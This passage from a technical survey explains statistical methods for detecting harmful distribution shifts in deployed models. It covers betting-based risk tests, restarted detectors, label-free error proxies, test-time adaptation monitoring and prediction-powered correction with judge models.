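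An alarm also doesn't show how far the risk exceeded the limit. To find out, a user can bet against several limits at once, such as 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and reject a limit only after rejecting all the lower ones. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a false rejection can happen only if the test rejects the lowest limit that the risk never exceeded, and the probability of that is at most δ.

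The betting test can raise an alarm even if the running risk never exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.10 and the risk alternates between 0 and 0.2:

0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, …

The running risk is 0.10 after every even step and lower after every odd one. A bettor may stake nothing on odd steps and 1.11 on even steps, since the step number is known in advance. Log wealth then grows by 0.044 on average at each even step, so wealth takes about 104 points to reach 10, and an alarm is certain in the long run. The test is therefore valid for the every-step null but not for the running-risk null.

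The closed-form bet would probably stay small in this example if it used the whole history, because the average loss stays close to 0.10. With a window of the last 50 points, however, it would gain wealth when the risk swings more slowly. If the risk is 0 for 500 points and 0.2 for the next 500, the bettor stakes nothing during the first half and very probably reaches a wealth of 10 during the second, even though the running risk never exceeds 0.10.

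The problem comes from changing the bets. With a constant λ, the betting test is also valid for the running risk. To see this, divide each factor by its expected value given the past, 1 + λ(r_i − c). The product of these ratios is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1. The wealth equals this martingale multiplied by all the expected values, and since 1 + x ≤ e^x, their product is at most

exp(λ[(r_1 − c) + … + (r_t − c)]).

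If the running risk is at most c, the sum in the exponent is at most 0, so the wealth never exceeds the martingale and Ville's inequality applies. The bettor can also split the starting capital among several constant bets. Choe and Ramdas test their weak null this way, using the exponential factors behind the conjugate-mixture bound. Constant bets avoid alarms about brief rises in risk that earlier good performance offsets, but the bettor keeps losing money while the model performs well.

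### Monitoring many thresholds at once

Timans and colleagues run one test for each candidate value of the model's threshold ψ, such as the probability above which a label enters the prediction set. A lower threshold then gives larger sets and fewer misses. They keep a list of the thresholds whose tests still have wealth below 1/δ. The list shrinks as the shift gets worse, and an empty list suggests that the model itself needs an update.

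The false-alarm guarantee holds for each threshold separately. As with tests for several groups, a user can make it hold for 100 candidate thresholds at once by raising the required wealth from 10 to 1,000. In the miscoverage example, this triples the expected wait from 52 points to 156.

This correction doesn't make the remaining thresholds safe to use, because a bad threshold stays on the list until there is enough evidence against it. The list starts with every candidate, including ψ = 1, which produces empty prediction sets that always miss. Someone who always picks the highest remaining threshold, to keep the sets small, would start with ψ = 1. Once the test rejected it, they would move to the next bad threshold still on the list.

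Users who switch between thresholds can instead run one more wealth process on the losses they incur. If they choose each threshold from past data, r_t is the expected loss of the threshold in use at time t, and the proof above applies unchanged.

If the distribution stays fixed, a user can also prove a threshold safe by betting in the other direction, with factors 1 + λ(c − z). If miscoverage is 0.05 and the limit is 0.10, betting with the best λ takes about 138 points to reach a wealth of 10.

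### Three experiments

Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on three streams, with the limit and δ both set to 0.1. They used about 100 candidate thresholds, repeated each experiment 50 times and received every true label immediately.

In the first experiment, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs had to flag outliers, which were pictures of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. It flagged an image if its predicted probabilities were spread widely enough over the ten classes. False flags and missed outliers both counted as errors. The share of outliers started at zero and rose by five percentage points every 200 steps.

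The second experiment used satellite images of land use from the Wild-Time benchmark. A classifier trained on images from 2002 to 2012 produced prediction sets for images from 2013 to 2017, with 365 steps for each year. Miscoverage fell slightly in the second year and then rose sharply.

The third experiment used about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine whose compressor gradually wore out. A model trained on the early, healthy period predicted the compressor's condition, and the prediction set was an interval around its estimate.

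The team compared the betting test with three alternatives. The simplest, the plain average, raises an alarm when the average observed loss exceeds 0.1 and has no false-alarm guarantee. The second adds the terms λ_i(z_i − c) instead of multiplying factors. The third uses the empirical-Bernstein factors with shrinking bets. The table gives the mean delays in steps of one data point each. Its last column shows the share of thresholds at which the plain average raised false alarms in more than 10% of runs.

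| Stream and window | Betting | Sum | Empirical Bernstein | Plain average | Too many false alarms (plain average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers, no window | 563 | 694 | 807 | 408 | 4% |
| Outliers, 50 steps | 349 | 444 | 833 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images, no window | 262 | 340 | 324 | 166 | 2% |
| Satellite images, 50 steps | 239 | 309 | 334 | 101 | 6% |
| Turbine, no window | 1,416 | 1,469 | 3,527 | 1,373 | 0% |
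| Turbine, 50 steps | 394 | 438 | 1,077 | 146 | 9% |

The betting test was faster than the other two wealth processes in every row, and none of the three raised a false alarm in any run. The plain average was even faster, but with a short window it often exceeded the 10% limit. On a stream with no outliers, the plain average with a ten-step window raised too many false alarms at 34% of thresholds, while the betting test again had none.

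With no false alarms in 50 runs, the true false alarm rate for a single threshold could still be as high as about 6%. The result therefore fits the guarantee and suggests that the test is cautious. The team counted an alarm as false only if it came before the risk first exceeded the limit, so an alarm during a later period of acceptable risk counted as correct, in line with the null hypothesis.

The window helped most on the turbine data, where a long healthy period preceded the harm. It didn't help the empirical-Bernstein process on the outlier stream, because that process's bets shrink to about 0.1 by step 1,000 if the error rate is near the limit. This makes the process a weak competitor when the shift comes late. The comparison also leaves out the full two-bound test with its conjugate-mixture sequence, so it doesn't show which approach is faster.

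The delays look long partly because the team measured them from the first step at which the risk exceeded the limit, even slightly. At a risk of 0.11, even the best bettor would need more than 4,000 points. Many alarms on the outlier stream probably came only after the share of outliers had risen further. When every image became an outlier early in the stream, the mean delay was only 91 steps, probably mostly because the test could not raise an alarm in the first 100 steps, while its estimates settled.

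Larger batches shortened the delay in steps but required many more labels. On the outlier stream with a 50-step window, the mean delay was 349 steps (349 labels) with one image per step, 176 steps (1,760 labels) with ten, and 131 steps (6,550 labels) with 50.

The waste comes from averaging the factors within each batch. In the miscoverage example, the cap on the bet is 5, so the log wealth can grow by at most ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 per batch on average, however large the batch. Reaching a wealth of 10 takes about six batches, or 300 labels if each batch has 50. If the points in a batch are independent given the past, multiplying their factors is also valid, and with the best bet the wealth would typically reach 10 in one or two batches.

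## Restarting the test and how long detection takes

Refunding what a bettor loses while a model performs well speeds up detection, but it also makes a false alarm certain on a long enough stream. Many engineers accept this as long as false alarms are rare.

### Why a late change takes longer to detect

Any test whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most some small δ must become stricter over time. Suppose a healthy model has a miscoverage of 0.10, and divide the stream into windows of ten points. The chances that the first false alarm falls in each window add up to at most δ, so they must shrink towards zero and eventually fall far below one in ten billion, the chance that the healthy model misses ten times in a row. From then on, the test cannot raise an alarm for almost any run of ten misses, even if the model has failed completely. The same argument works for windows of any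 length, so no upper limit on the detection delay holds for every possible time of change.

How quickly the delay grows depends on the test. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) analyses a simple test that follows a single confidence sequence and raises an alarm when two of its intervals no longer overlap. If the mean changes by Δ after T points, the next u points move the overall average by only about Δu/T. The intervals are roughly 1/√T wide, so u has to reach about √T/Δ, ignoring constants and logarithms. Four times as much data before the change therefore doubles the delay. The delay still grows more slowly than it does for the running risk with a tolerance, where it is proportional to T.

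A better design makes the delay grow only with the logarithm of T. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, start a new confidence sequence at every point n and note that the total false-alarm probability stays below δ if the nth sequence is given a share of 6δ/(π²n²). In the earlier miscoverage example, with a limit of 0.10, a rise to 0.20, δ = 0.1 and the best bet, a betting test that starts at the change needs about 375 points if the change comes at point 1,000, and about 685 if it comes at point 1,000,000. The worst-case delay is still unlimited, but this may not matter to someone who replaces the model every year.

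### Average run length and restarted tests

The alternative guarantee is on the average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm if no harmful change ever happens. Podkopaev and Ramdas turn their risk test into a change detector with a method that Gary Lorden published in 1971. They start a fresh test at every point and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ.

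The proof for betting tests has a new bettor join before each point with a capital of 1. Because all the games are fair or unfavourable, the bettors' expected total wealth at the time of the alarm is at most the expected number of bettors who have joined, which is the average run length. One of them holds at least 1/δ at that time, so the average run length is at least 1/δ. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this argument into a general framework that also covers dependent data.

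With restarts, δ controls the average number of points between false alarms, and δ = 0.01 guarantees an average of only 100. A service with 100,000 cases a day that wants at most about one false alarm a year needs an average run length of 36.5 million. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of this number. In the miscoverage example, the best bettor needs about 223 points for an average run length of 20,000 and about 392 for 36.5 million, however late the change comes. Without restarts, a constant bet needed about 1,790 points to detect a change that came after 1,000 good ones, even with a threshold of only 10.

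No detector can do much better. Ramdas and colleagues note that even for someone who knows the distributions before and after the change, the shortest possible delay is roughly the logarithm of the average run length divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the two distributions are. In this example the divergence equals the growth rate of 0.044 per point. Users who don't know how far the risk will rise can split each stake among, say, ten bet sizes, which adds at most about 52 points to the delay if one of the sizes is close to the best.

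A detector can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, one that raises an alarm immediately half the time, and otherwise after 40,000 points, has an average run length of about 20,000. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that detectors built from restarted bets can't behave like this, because their chance of a false alarm within the first t points is at most tδ. With a guaranteed average of 20,000, that chance is at most 5% in the first 1,000 points. If users decide when to stop monitoring as the data come in, the bound still holds with the expected stopping time in place of t.

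Restarting is expensive if every test needs its own calculations. After t points there are t tests to update, so the total work grows with t². But if all the bettors place the same bet on each new point, one number is enough to track the richest of them:

W_t = (1 + λ_t(z_t − c)) × max(W_{t−1}, 1).

Whenever the richest bettor's capital falls below 1, the newest bettor takes over. This is a form of CUSUM, a method from the 1950s. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure tracks the total wealth of all the bettors instead:

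S_t = (1 + λ_t(z_t − c)) × (S_{t−1} + 1).

At the same threshold and with the same guarantee, the bettors' total wealth triggers an alarm no later than the richest bettor's wealth does. These shortcuts don't apply if each test's bets depend on its own data or if each test computes its own confidence bound.

Shin and colleagues tried their framework on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that lost most of its games in 2010–11. They assumed the team's average margin of victory was initially at most −1 point and monitored for a rise above 1. They set the guaranteed average run length to 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, and the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

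Restarting also changes which alarms count as false. In the earlier example of a model that does worse at weekends, the weekly average is acceptable, but a test that starts on a Saturday may find enough evidence to raise an alarm before Monday. The guarantee against false alarms doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to streams whose risk stays within the limit at every step.

Users who compare against a source bound should also stop splitting δ evenly between source and target. An average run length of 20,000 requires δ = 0.00005. In the label-shift example with 1,000 holdout points, giving half of that to the source would widen the source margin from 0.026 to about 0.048. If δ_S stays at 0.05 instead, the average run length is still at least 0.95/δ_T, but up to one holdout sample in 20 may lead to much more frequent false alarms.

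### Backward confidence sequences

For users who have neither a fixed limit nor a holdout sample, Shekhar and Ramdas compare a model's recent data with its earlier record. At each time n they compute two confidence sequences. The forward one starts at the first point of the stream, and the backward one starts at point n and works back through the data. Before a change, both settle around the same value. After a change, the early part of the backward sequence uses only data from after the change. The detector raises an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap.

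To detect only harmful shifts, they check whether a lower bound on the recent risk exceeds an upper bound on the earlier risk. This resembles the two-bound test, with the first stretch of deployment as the holdout sample. It can't detect a shift that happened before deployment began, and a slow decline in performance is harder to detect because it also raises the baseline risk.

By time N, the detector has used one forward and N backward sequences, and each fails with probability at most α. The chance of a false alarm by then is at most (N + 1)α, which implies an average run length of at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. With α = 0.01, this lower bound is only 48.5 points.

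The expected delay no longer grows with T, provided that the good period was long enough to estimate the earlier risk and that the forward sequence was correct during it. It is at most 3/(1 − α) times the number of new points after which the widths of the two sequences add up to less than Δ. For losses between 0 and 1 with a known earlier risk, the delay is at most of the order of

σ²(ln(1/Δ) + ln(1/α)) / Δ²,

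where σ² is the variance of the loss after the change. Doubling the harm thus cuts the delay to roughly a quarter.

Their harmful-shift experiment uses the two overlapping classes from the label-shift example, but makes them equally common. The classifier separates them with a vertical line and misclassifies about 16% of points. The two centres then rotate around the origin while the classifier stays the same. In the main example, the error rate rises by 0.16 after 800 points, which corresponds to a rotation of about 62 degrees. When they varied the size of the rise, Δ, the average delay fell roughly as 1/Δ², as the theory predicts. In a similar simulation, the mean of a bounded variable rose from 0.4 to 0.6 after 800 points, and in the run they plotted, the test raised an alarm 63 points later.

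These simulations confirm how delay depends on harm, but they use independent data and no tolerance. Independence matters because most confidence sequences rely on the order in which the data arrived, and reading dependent data backwards can break them. Shekhar and Ramdas's follow-up therefore starts a new forward sequence at every point instead, and raises an alarm when no single value lies in all the intervals. The average run length is then at least 1/α, about twice the earlier guarantee, with the same bound on the delay. The method still requires computing a new sequence for every point, although users can start new ones less often.

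### Evidence that martingales detect harm sooner

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) found that conformal martingales detected harmful shifts several times sooner than the risk test did. They used three regression datasets, on medical expenditure, bicycle sharing and superconductors. A neural network made the predictions, and conformal prediction turned them into intervals. After 100 deployment points, they created a concept shift by biasing the labels according to selected inputs.

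The martingale scored each point by the size of its prediction error, and the risk test tracked miscoverage with a tolerance of zero. Both had a false-alarm probability of at most 0.01. A second comparison used a Shiryaev–Roberts version of the martingale and a restarted risk test, both with an average run length of 20,000. The table gives the mean detection delay, in points, over 200 runs.

| Dataset | Martingale | Risk test | Restarted martingale | Restarted risk test | Restarted risk test, batches of 50 |
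|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 115 | 475 | 102 | 111 | 195 |
| Bicycle sharing | 192 | 608 | 157 | 157 | 244 |
| Superconductors | 170 | 813 | 142 | 188 | 288 |

Without restarts, the risk test took three to five times as long. With restarts, the gap nearly closed. It vanished on the bicycle data, and the nine-point difference on the medical data is less than twice its standard error. Only the superconductor data still show a clear advantage for the martingale. (A weighted martingale, which the team designed to tolerate expected changes in the inputs, was about as fast as the ordinary one.)

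In similar runs with the change after 200 points, the restarted risk test took between 82 and 214 seconds to compute, while the restarted martingale took less than one second. Checking only after every 50 points cut the risk test's computing time to about 0.2 seconds or less, but raised its detection delay by about 85 to 100 points.

### Why the earlier simulations found martingales slow

The martingales that Podkopaev and Ramdas ran on label shift had often missed harmful changes. The two studies differ in almost every setting:

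| | Podkopaev and Ramdas | Prinster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source data before the shift | None, or 100 points | A calibration set and 100 points |
| Score | Probability of labels ranked above the true one | Size of the prediction error |
| Bets | On small p-values | On small or large p-values |
| Shift | Label shift, sudden or gradual | Concept shift, sudden |
| Tolerance of the risk test | 0.05 | 0 |

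The amount of source data probably matters most. In the label-shift simulation with 100 source points, the error rate jumps from 0.127 to 0.260. With a very large source sample, the best bettor that uses only whether each prediction was right would need about 72 points to reach a wealth of 100. With only 100 source points, the new errors soon become part of the reference sample, so the logarithm of the best bettor's wealth grows by only about 5 in total, however long the stream. Reaching a wealth of 100 requires 4.6, so a bettor that must also learn the size of the shift will often fail. The score in the simulation also ranked errors by the model's confidence, which may have helped a little.

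By contrast, Prinster and colleagues put a third of each dataset into the calibration set in their experiments with benign shifts. If they did the same here, the martingale had about 11,000 source points for the medical data, so this ceiling would have been about a hundred times higher.

The choice of bets probably matters less. When errors become more common, betting on small p-values is right, so the earlier study's narrower bets should not have slowed detection. The bettor in the later study spread its capital over five strategies, one of which never gains or loses, so its wealth could not fall below 0.2 before the change.

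The score could explain part of the martingale's speed. Miscoverage records only misses, while the size of the error also reflects smaller changes. Suppose a shift gives the p-values a density of 1.5 − p, so that large errors become more common. The best bettor on the p-values reaches a wealth of 100 after about 108 points. Miscoverage rises only from 10% to 14.5%, so the best bettor on misses needs about 460 points to reach the same wealth. This gap is close to the one on the medical data.

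But the restarted tests count against this explanation, because the restarted risk test also used only misses and took little longer than the restarted martingale. The single risk test's betting scheme is a more likely cause. The usual bets for confidence sequences shrink as data accumulate, so they may have been too small by the time of the change. A restarted test begins again with large bets and has no good points to offset. If this is right, much of the gap comes from one betting scheme and would shrink with another. The comparison leaves out the monitor of Timans and colleagues, whose bets grow when recent losses rise. It also matches the detectors by their guaranteed run lengths, so their actual false-alarm rates may differ.

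### Tolerances and benign shifts

The comparison gives good evidence that martingales are fast when the shift is sudden, calibration data are plentiful and any rise in risk should raise an alarm. A tolerance would slow the risk test further. In the label-shift example, with a known source risk and a threshold of 100, the best betting strategy needs about 72 points with no tolerance and about 216 with a tolerance of 0.05. The martingale has no tolerance to set. If the score only records whether each prediction is right or wrong, and the source sample is large, the martingale makes the same bets as a risk test with zero tolerance, except that it may also bet that errors will become rarer.

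All the shifts in the speed comparison were harmful, so it did not test whether the martingale would raise alarms about benign ones. In another experiment, Prinster and colleagues shifted the medical data towards younger, better-educated patients. Coverage rose above its 90% target, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm with and without restarts. They did not run the risk test on this shift. The test's null hypothesis would have been true, so its false-alarm guarantee would have applied.

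Whether the martingale's faster detection justifies its extra alarms depends on the cost of a miss and the cost of a review. On the medical data, the martingale was 360 points faster than the risk test without restarts. If miscoverage had risen by 0.15, this would have avoided about 54 misses. At the earlier prices of $50 per miss and $20,000 per review, that saves $2,700, so the martingale would need to detect more than seven harmful shifts for every benign one it flags. If each miss costs $1,000, it saves $54,000, and the martingale is worthwhile even with two unnecessary reviews for every harmful shift. The restarted risk test was only nine points slower than the martingale, so using the martingale instead would avoid about one miss.

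## Monitoring when labels are scarce, late or missing

All the risk tests so far need true labels, and changes in the inputs are a poor substitute for them. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) applied a model that predicts Californians' incomes to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The average inputs differed from California's by a similar amount in both places, but the error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

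Under concept shift, the inputs may not change at all. Suppose two streams have identical inputs, but the model is usually right on the first and often wrong on the second. A test without labels receives the same data from both, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm on either. If its false-alarm probability on the first stream is at most δ, its chance of detecting the harm on the second is also at most δ, however much unlabeled data it receives.

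*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) found this limit in a study of 590,540 online card transactions. A monitor that combined the inputs with the model's scores and uncertainty detected every artificial shift that affected the inputs, but none that changed only the link between inputs and fraud. Fraudsters try to create the second kind of shift by making their transactions look ordinary.

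Any label-free risk test has to assume a link between the loss and a loss proxy, which can be computed without labels. If that assumption fails, the false-alarm guarantee may fail too.

### Counting likely errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the main model's loss on each input. They use labelled source data to choose two thresholds, one above which a true loss counts as high and one above which an estimated loss is flagged. Among the pairs for which fewer than 20% of flags are wrong, they pick the pair that catches the most high losses. They don't trust the estimated losses enough to average them, so in deployment the test counts flags.

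The count relates to the true rate of high losses through a simple identity:

share of high losses = share flagged − share wrongly flagged + share missed.

Without labels, only the share of cases flagged is known. Amoukou and colleagues estimate the share that should be flagged by taking the share flagged in deployment and subtracting the share wrongly flagged on the source data. They leave out missed cases, which can only lower the estimate. The estimate is therefore a lower bound if wrong flags are, on average, no more common in deployment than on the source data.

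The table shows a made-up example, with counts per 1,000 cases. The last column is the number of all flags minus the 15 wrong flags on the source.

| Stream | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | All high losses | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 75 | 15 | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| Harmful shift | 200 | 40 | 60 | 260 | 225 |
| Benign shift | 75 | 165 | 25 | 100 | 225 |

Both shifts produce 240 flags, so the test can't distinguish them. With a tolerance of 0.05, the limit is 150 high losses per 1,000, and the test will eventually raise an alarm on both streams. The second alarm is false because the error estimator began to rate the inputs as difficult while the main model still performed well on them.

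The bound is also loose. Even on the source data, it is 75 per 1,000 cases when the true number of high losses is 100, so it must rise by more than 25 before the test can detect a shift. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which compares the bound with the 75 correctly flagged source cases instead of all 100 high losses. This version detects more shifts, but its null hypothesis is no longer about the total rate of high losses. If the estimator started flagging the 25 cases it used to miss, the bound would rise from 75 to 100 even if high losses were no more common.

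Amoukou and colleagues tested the second version on 7,273 artificial shifts in four tabular datasets. They removed part of the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one feature, and gradually brought such cases back in deployment. The error estimators were poor, explaining at most about a quarter of the variance in the losses, but the test still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler test that averaged the estimated losses detected 67%, with 41% of its alarms false. These rates are not directly comparable, because the team judged each test against the same test run on true losses, which counted 2,971 shifts as harmful for the main test and 1,218 for the simpler one.

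A comparison on US census data used the same definition of harm for both tests. A separate model was trained for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied to other states and years. The flag-based test detected 48% of the shifts that raised the error rate, while the averaging test detected 1%. The flag-based test took about 430 data points on average to detect a shift, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

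The approach works best when the main model is weak on a recognisable group and that group becomes more common. In an experiment with celebrity portraits, the model did badly on blond men, who were oversampled after about 5,000 images. The flag-based test then performed almost as well as the version that used true losses, while averaging the estimated losses caused a long delay in detection.

The assumption about wrong flags held in only about half of the tabular and census shifts. When it failed, the excess of wrong flags was often below 0.01. Amoukou and colleagues call this small compared with their allowed false-alarm probability of 0.2, but the two numbers aren't comparable, because the excess is a share of cases. An excess of 0.01 has the same effect as lowering the tolerance by 0.01. That hardly matters when the tolerance is 0.05, but it matters in these experiments, where the tolerance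 was zero.

### Models that keep adapting

In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself on each unlabelled batch, for example by adjusting some of its parameters to make its predictions more confident. This can compensate for noise or blur, but it can also lead to collapse, where the model gives every input the same label.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor such models without a separate error estimator. As a proxy for error, they use the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its top-ranked label. If the probabilities are well calibrated, this is the chance that the prediction is wrong. The method doesn't require good calibration, because the uncertainty only has to separate likely errors from likely successes.

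Adaptation tends to lower the uncertainty of all predictions, so a fixed threshold would soon flag nothing. After every update, the team runs the new model on 1,000 labelled source points and picks the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed errors against wrong flags.

They also weaken the earlier assumption. For misclassification, they require that at every time

average share wrongly flagged ≤ source share wrongly flagged + average share missed,

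and conclude that

running risk ≥ average share flagged − source share wrongly flagged.

By the identity above, these two inequalities are equivalent. No weaker assumption would therefore give this bound, but making it means assuming exactly what the user needs to know. In the table, the harmful shift satisfies this assumption, since 40 ≤ 15 + 60, but violates the condition of Amoukou and colleagues. The benign shift violates both, since 165 > 15 + 25.

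For losses that can take any value between 0 and 1, the method counts a loss as high if it exceeds some level τ, and multiplies the right-hand side of the bound by τ. The bound remains valid because each high loss contributes at least τ to the risk, but it becomes looser. The rest of the procedure is the test built from two confidence bounds, with a confidence sequence for the share flagged.

The team used a tolerance of 0.05 and a false-alarm probability of 0.2. When they gradually added noise to photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the label-free bound stayed close to the one computed from true labels. When they applied the strongest noise from the start, the test raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It also detected the large loss of accuracy on the yearbook portraits from the Wild-Time benchmark. On the satellite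 images, the risk rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, and the test correctly raised no alarm.

Schirmer and colleagues provoked a collapse by setting the learning rate of one adaptation method far too high. The model soon assigned every image to one class, and the alarm sounded shortly afterwards. A collapsed model can be very confident, so a fixed uncertainty threshold might have missed the collapse. The repeated calibration probably prevented this, because a collapsed model is wrong on nearly all the labelled source images, and the threshold with the best F1 score then flags almost everything.

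The assumption failed briefly at the start of the satellite stream, when the confidence bounds were still wide enough to absorb small violations. It failed throughout for an unadapted model under the strongest noise, because its threshold never changed. For methods that adapt only the last layer, the bound was too loose to trigger an alarm even under severe noise, because these methods rescale that layer in a way that makes all predictions about equally uncertain. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype, a typical point for each class, gave a tighter bound.

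In all these experiments the team had the labels and could check the assumption. A user without labels can't.

### Entropy and disagreement

Two other label-free approaches test for changes that often accompany harm, without bounding the risk.

*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a betting test to check whether the entropy of the model's predictions still has the same distribution as on the source data. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the labels. Schirmer and colleagues object that a change in entropy may or may not mean worse performance.

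Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, the average entropy of its predictions can change while its error rate stays the same. Suppose there are two classes, and on the source data the model is certain about half the cases and 80% confident about the rest. After a shift, it is 90% confident about every case. The error rate is 10% before and after, but the average entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.47 bits. A change in entropy indicates harm when the model stays calibrated and the new cases are harder on average. A fall in entropy can mean easier cases or a collapsed model.

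Disagreement tests check whether other models that fit the training data equally well would make different predictions on the new data. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced one called the Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), and Ginsberg describes it in detail in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (2023). The test trains a small ensemble of new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on a batch of unlabelled new data. It then repeats the training 100 times with fresh source data in place of the new batch, to measure how much disagreement is normal. It raises an alarm if the classifiers disagree with the deployed model more on the new batch than in 95% of these runs.

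The test can work with very little data. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs that other researchers collected to match the CIFAR-10 test set, and models do worse on it. With only 50 of these images, the Detectron detected the shift 83% of the time.

High disagreement shows that the training data do not determine how to label the new inputs. This is harmful if the deployed model labels them incorrectly, but it may label them correctly. Amoukou and colleagues illustrate this with data that move to a region where a perfect classifier is still correct, but where the boundary of another classifier with the same training predictions passes through.

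The result also depends on which alternative classifiers the test allows. In Ginsberg's example, the true boundary between two classes is a quadratic curve. Straight-line classifiers can't both fit the training data and disagree elsewhere, so they reveal no shift. Quadratic classifiers disagree only on data far from the training set, while more flexible ones disagree even on data close to it. Large neural networks eventually learn to disagree on everything, including fresh source data, so the user has to stop their training early.

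Amoukou and colleagues compared the Detectron with their own flag-based test on health survey data. With 3,500 points, the Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. The flag-based test detected 67%, and 2% of its alarms were false. The comparison may be unfair, because something in the set-up had evidently broken the Detectron's calibration. On batches of 100 points with no shift, it raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 cases, when a test calibrated at the 5% level should do so in about 85. The false alarms may therefore not come from its use of disagreement. The Detectron also tests one batch at a time, so anyone who runs it repeatedly has to correct for the repeated tests.

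### Correcting synthetic labels with a few true ones

A small number of true labels can remove the need for an assumption about the proxy. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines them with synthetic labels, which come from another model or from the deployed model itself. At each step, the estimate of the risk is

average synthetic loss on the unlabelled cases + (average true loss − average synthetic loss) on the labelled cases.

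For example, suppose a larger model acts as judge for a small one. The judge marks 75 of 300 unlabelled answers as wrong (25%). Another 20 answers have true labels. Of these, 4 are wrong (20%), but the judge marks 6 as wrong (30%). The judge overstates the error rate by ten percentage points on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate of the small model's error rate is 25% − 10% = 15%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. If s is the expected synthetic loss and r is the true risk, the expected value of the estimate is s + (r − s) = r. The method also multiplies both synthetic terms by a weight η. The expected value is then ηs + (r − ηs) = r, provided that η depends only on earlier data. The test built from two confidence bounds keeps its false-alarm guarantee when it uses these estimates,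 without any assumption about the judge.

A bad judge can add noise. Suppose the true risk is 0.20, the judge marks 20% of cases as wrong, and each step has one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. Using the true label alone gives a variance of 0.16. If the judge catches 80% of the errors, the best weight on its marks is about 0.70, which reduces the variance to 0.076. If its marks are unrelated to the true errors, a weight of 1 roughly doubles the variance, to 0.33. The researchers therefore estimate the best weight from the last 60 steps, which brings it close to zero for a useless judge.

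Detection speeds up by less than the fall in variance suggests, because the corrected estimate can lie between −η and 1 + η and the confidence bound has to allow for this wider range. In the example with the good judge, the variance falls by more than half. With an alarm threshold of 0.15 and δ_T = 0.2, the paper's approximate formula gives a delay of about 193 steps instead of 248, a reduction of only 22%.

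The experiments show gains of about this size. In the noisy-image and language-model experiments described earlier, 15 unlabelled cases were added at each step to the single true label. On the noisy images, with a larger network as judge, the correction shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160. The uncertainty-based test of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm during the stream, but it was designed for models that adapt, and the model in this experiment did not.

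In the second experiment, which monitored the small language model Qwen2-VL-2B, the test with only true labels had raised its alarm at about step 530. With larger language models as judges, the alarm came earlier the better the judge:

| Judge | Alarm with weight fixed at 1 | Alarm with adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
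| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best judge reduced the delay from about 250 steps to 170. The weakest one was almost useless with a fixed weight. In runs without harm, the false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

In the third experiment, a mobile-phone base station with 16 antennas decoded signals from one device while the angle of the incoming signal changed, which made the station's old estimate of the radio channel less accurate. In each block of transmissions, the station received one test symbol that it knew in advance, which served as the true label, and 32 data symbols without labels. The decoder's own best guesses, rather than a separate judge's, served as synthetic labels. The corrected test raised alarms earlier on average than the test that used only true labels, both when the angle moved steadily and when it changed direction.

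A model's own predictions can be used as labels to evaluate it only if the loss is suitable. If the loss records only whether a prediction is right or wrong, the predictions always match the labels, so the synthetic loss is zero and adds nothing. Squared loss avoids this problem because it also reflects the model's confidence. In the test on noisy images, the version that used squared loss with the model's own labels raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with 790 for true labels alone.

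### Labels that arrive late

Labels for card fraud take days or weeks to arrive, and those for clinical predictions can take months or years. If every label is delayed by the same amount, tests that use labels remain valid, but an alarm reflects how the model performed when it made the predictions, which is a year ago for a lender who waits a year for outcomes.

The guarantee may fail when a label's delay depends on the outcome. For example, customers may report a fraud within days, while a bank may count a payment as genuine only after 60 days without a complaint. In the first week after a payment, the only label it can receive is fraud, so every approved payment labelled by then is a model error. The bank can avoid this bias by leaving each payment out of the test until day 60, whatever its outcome.

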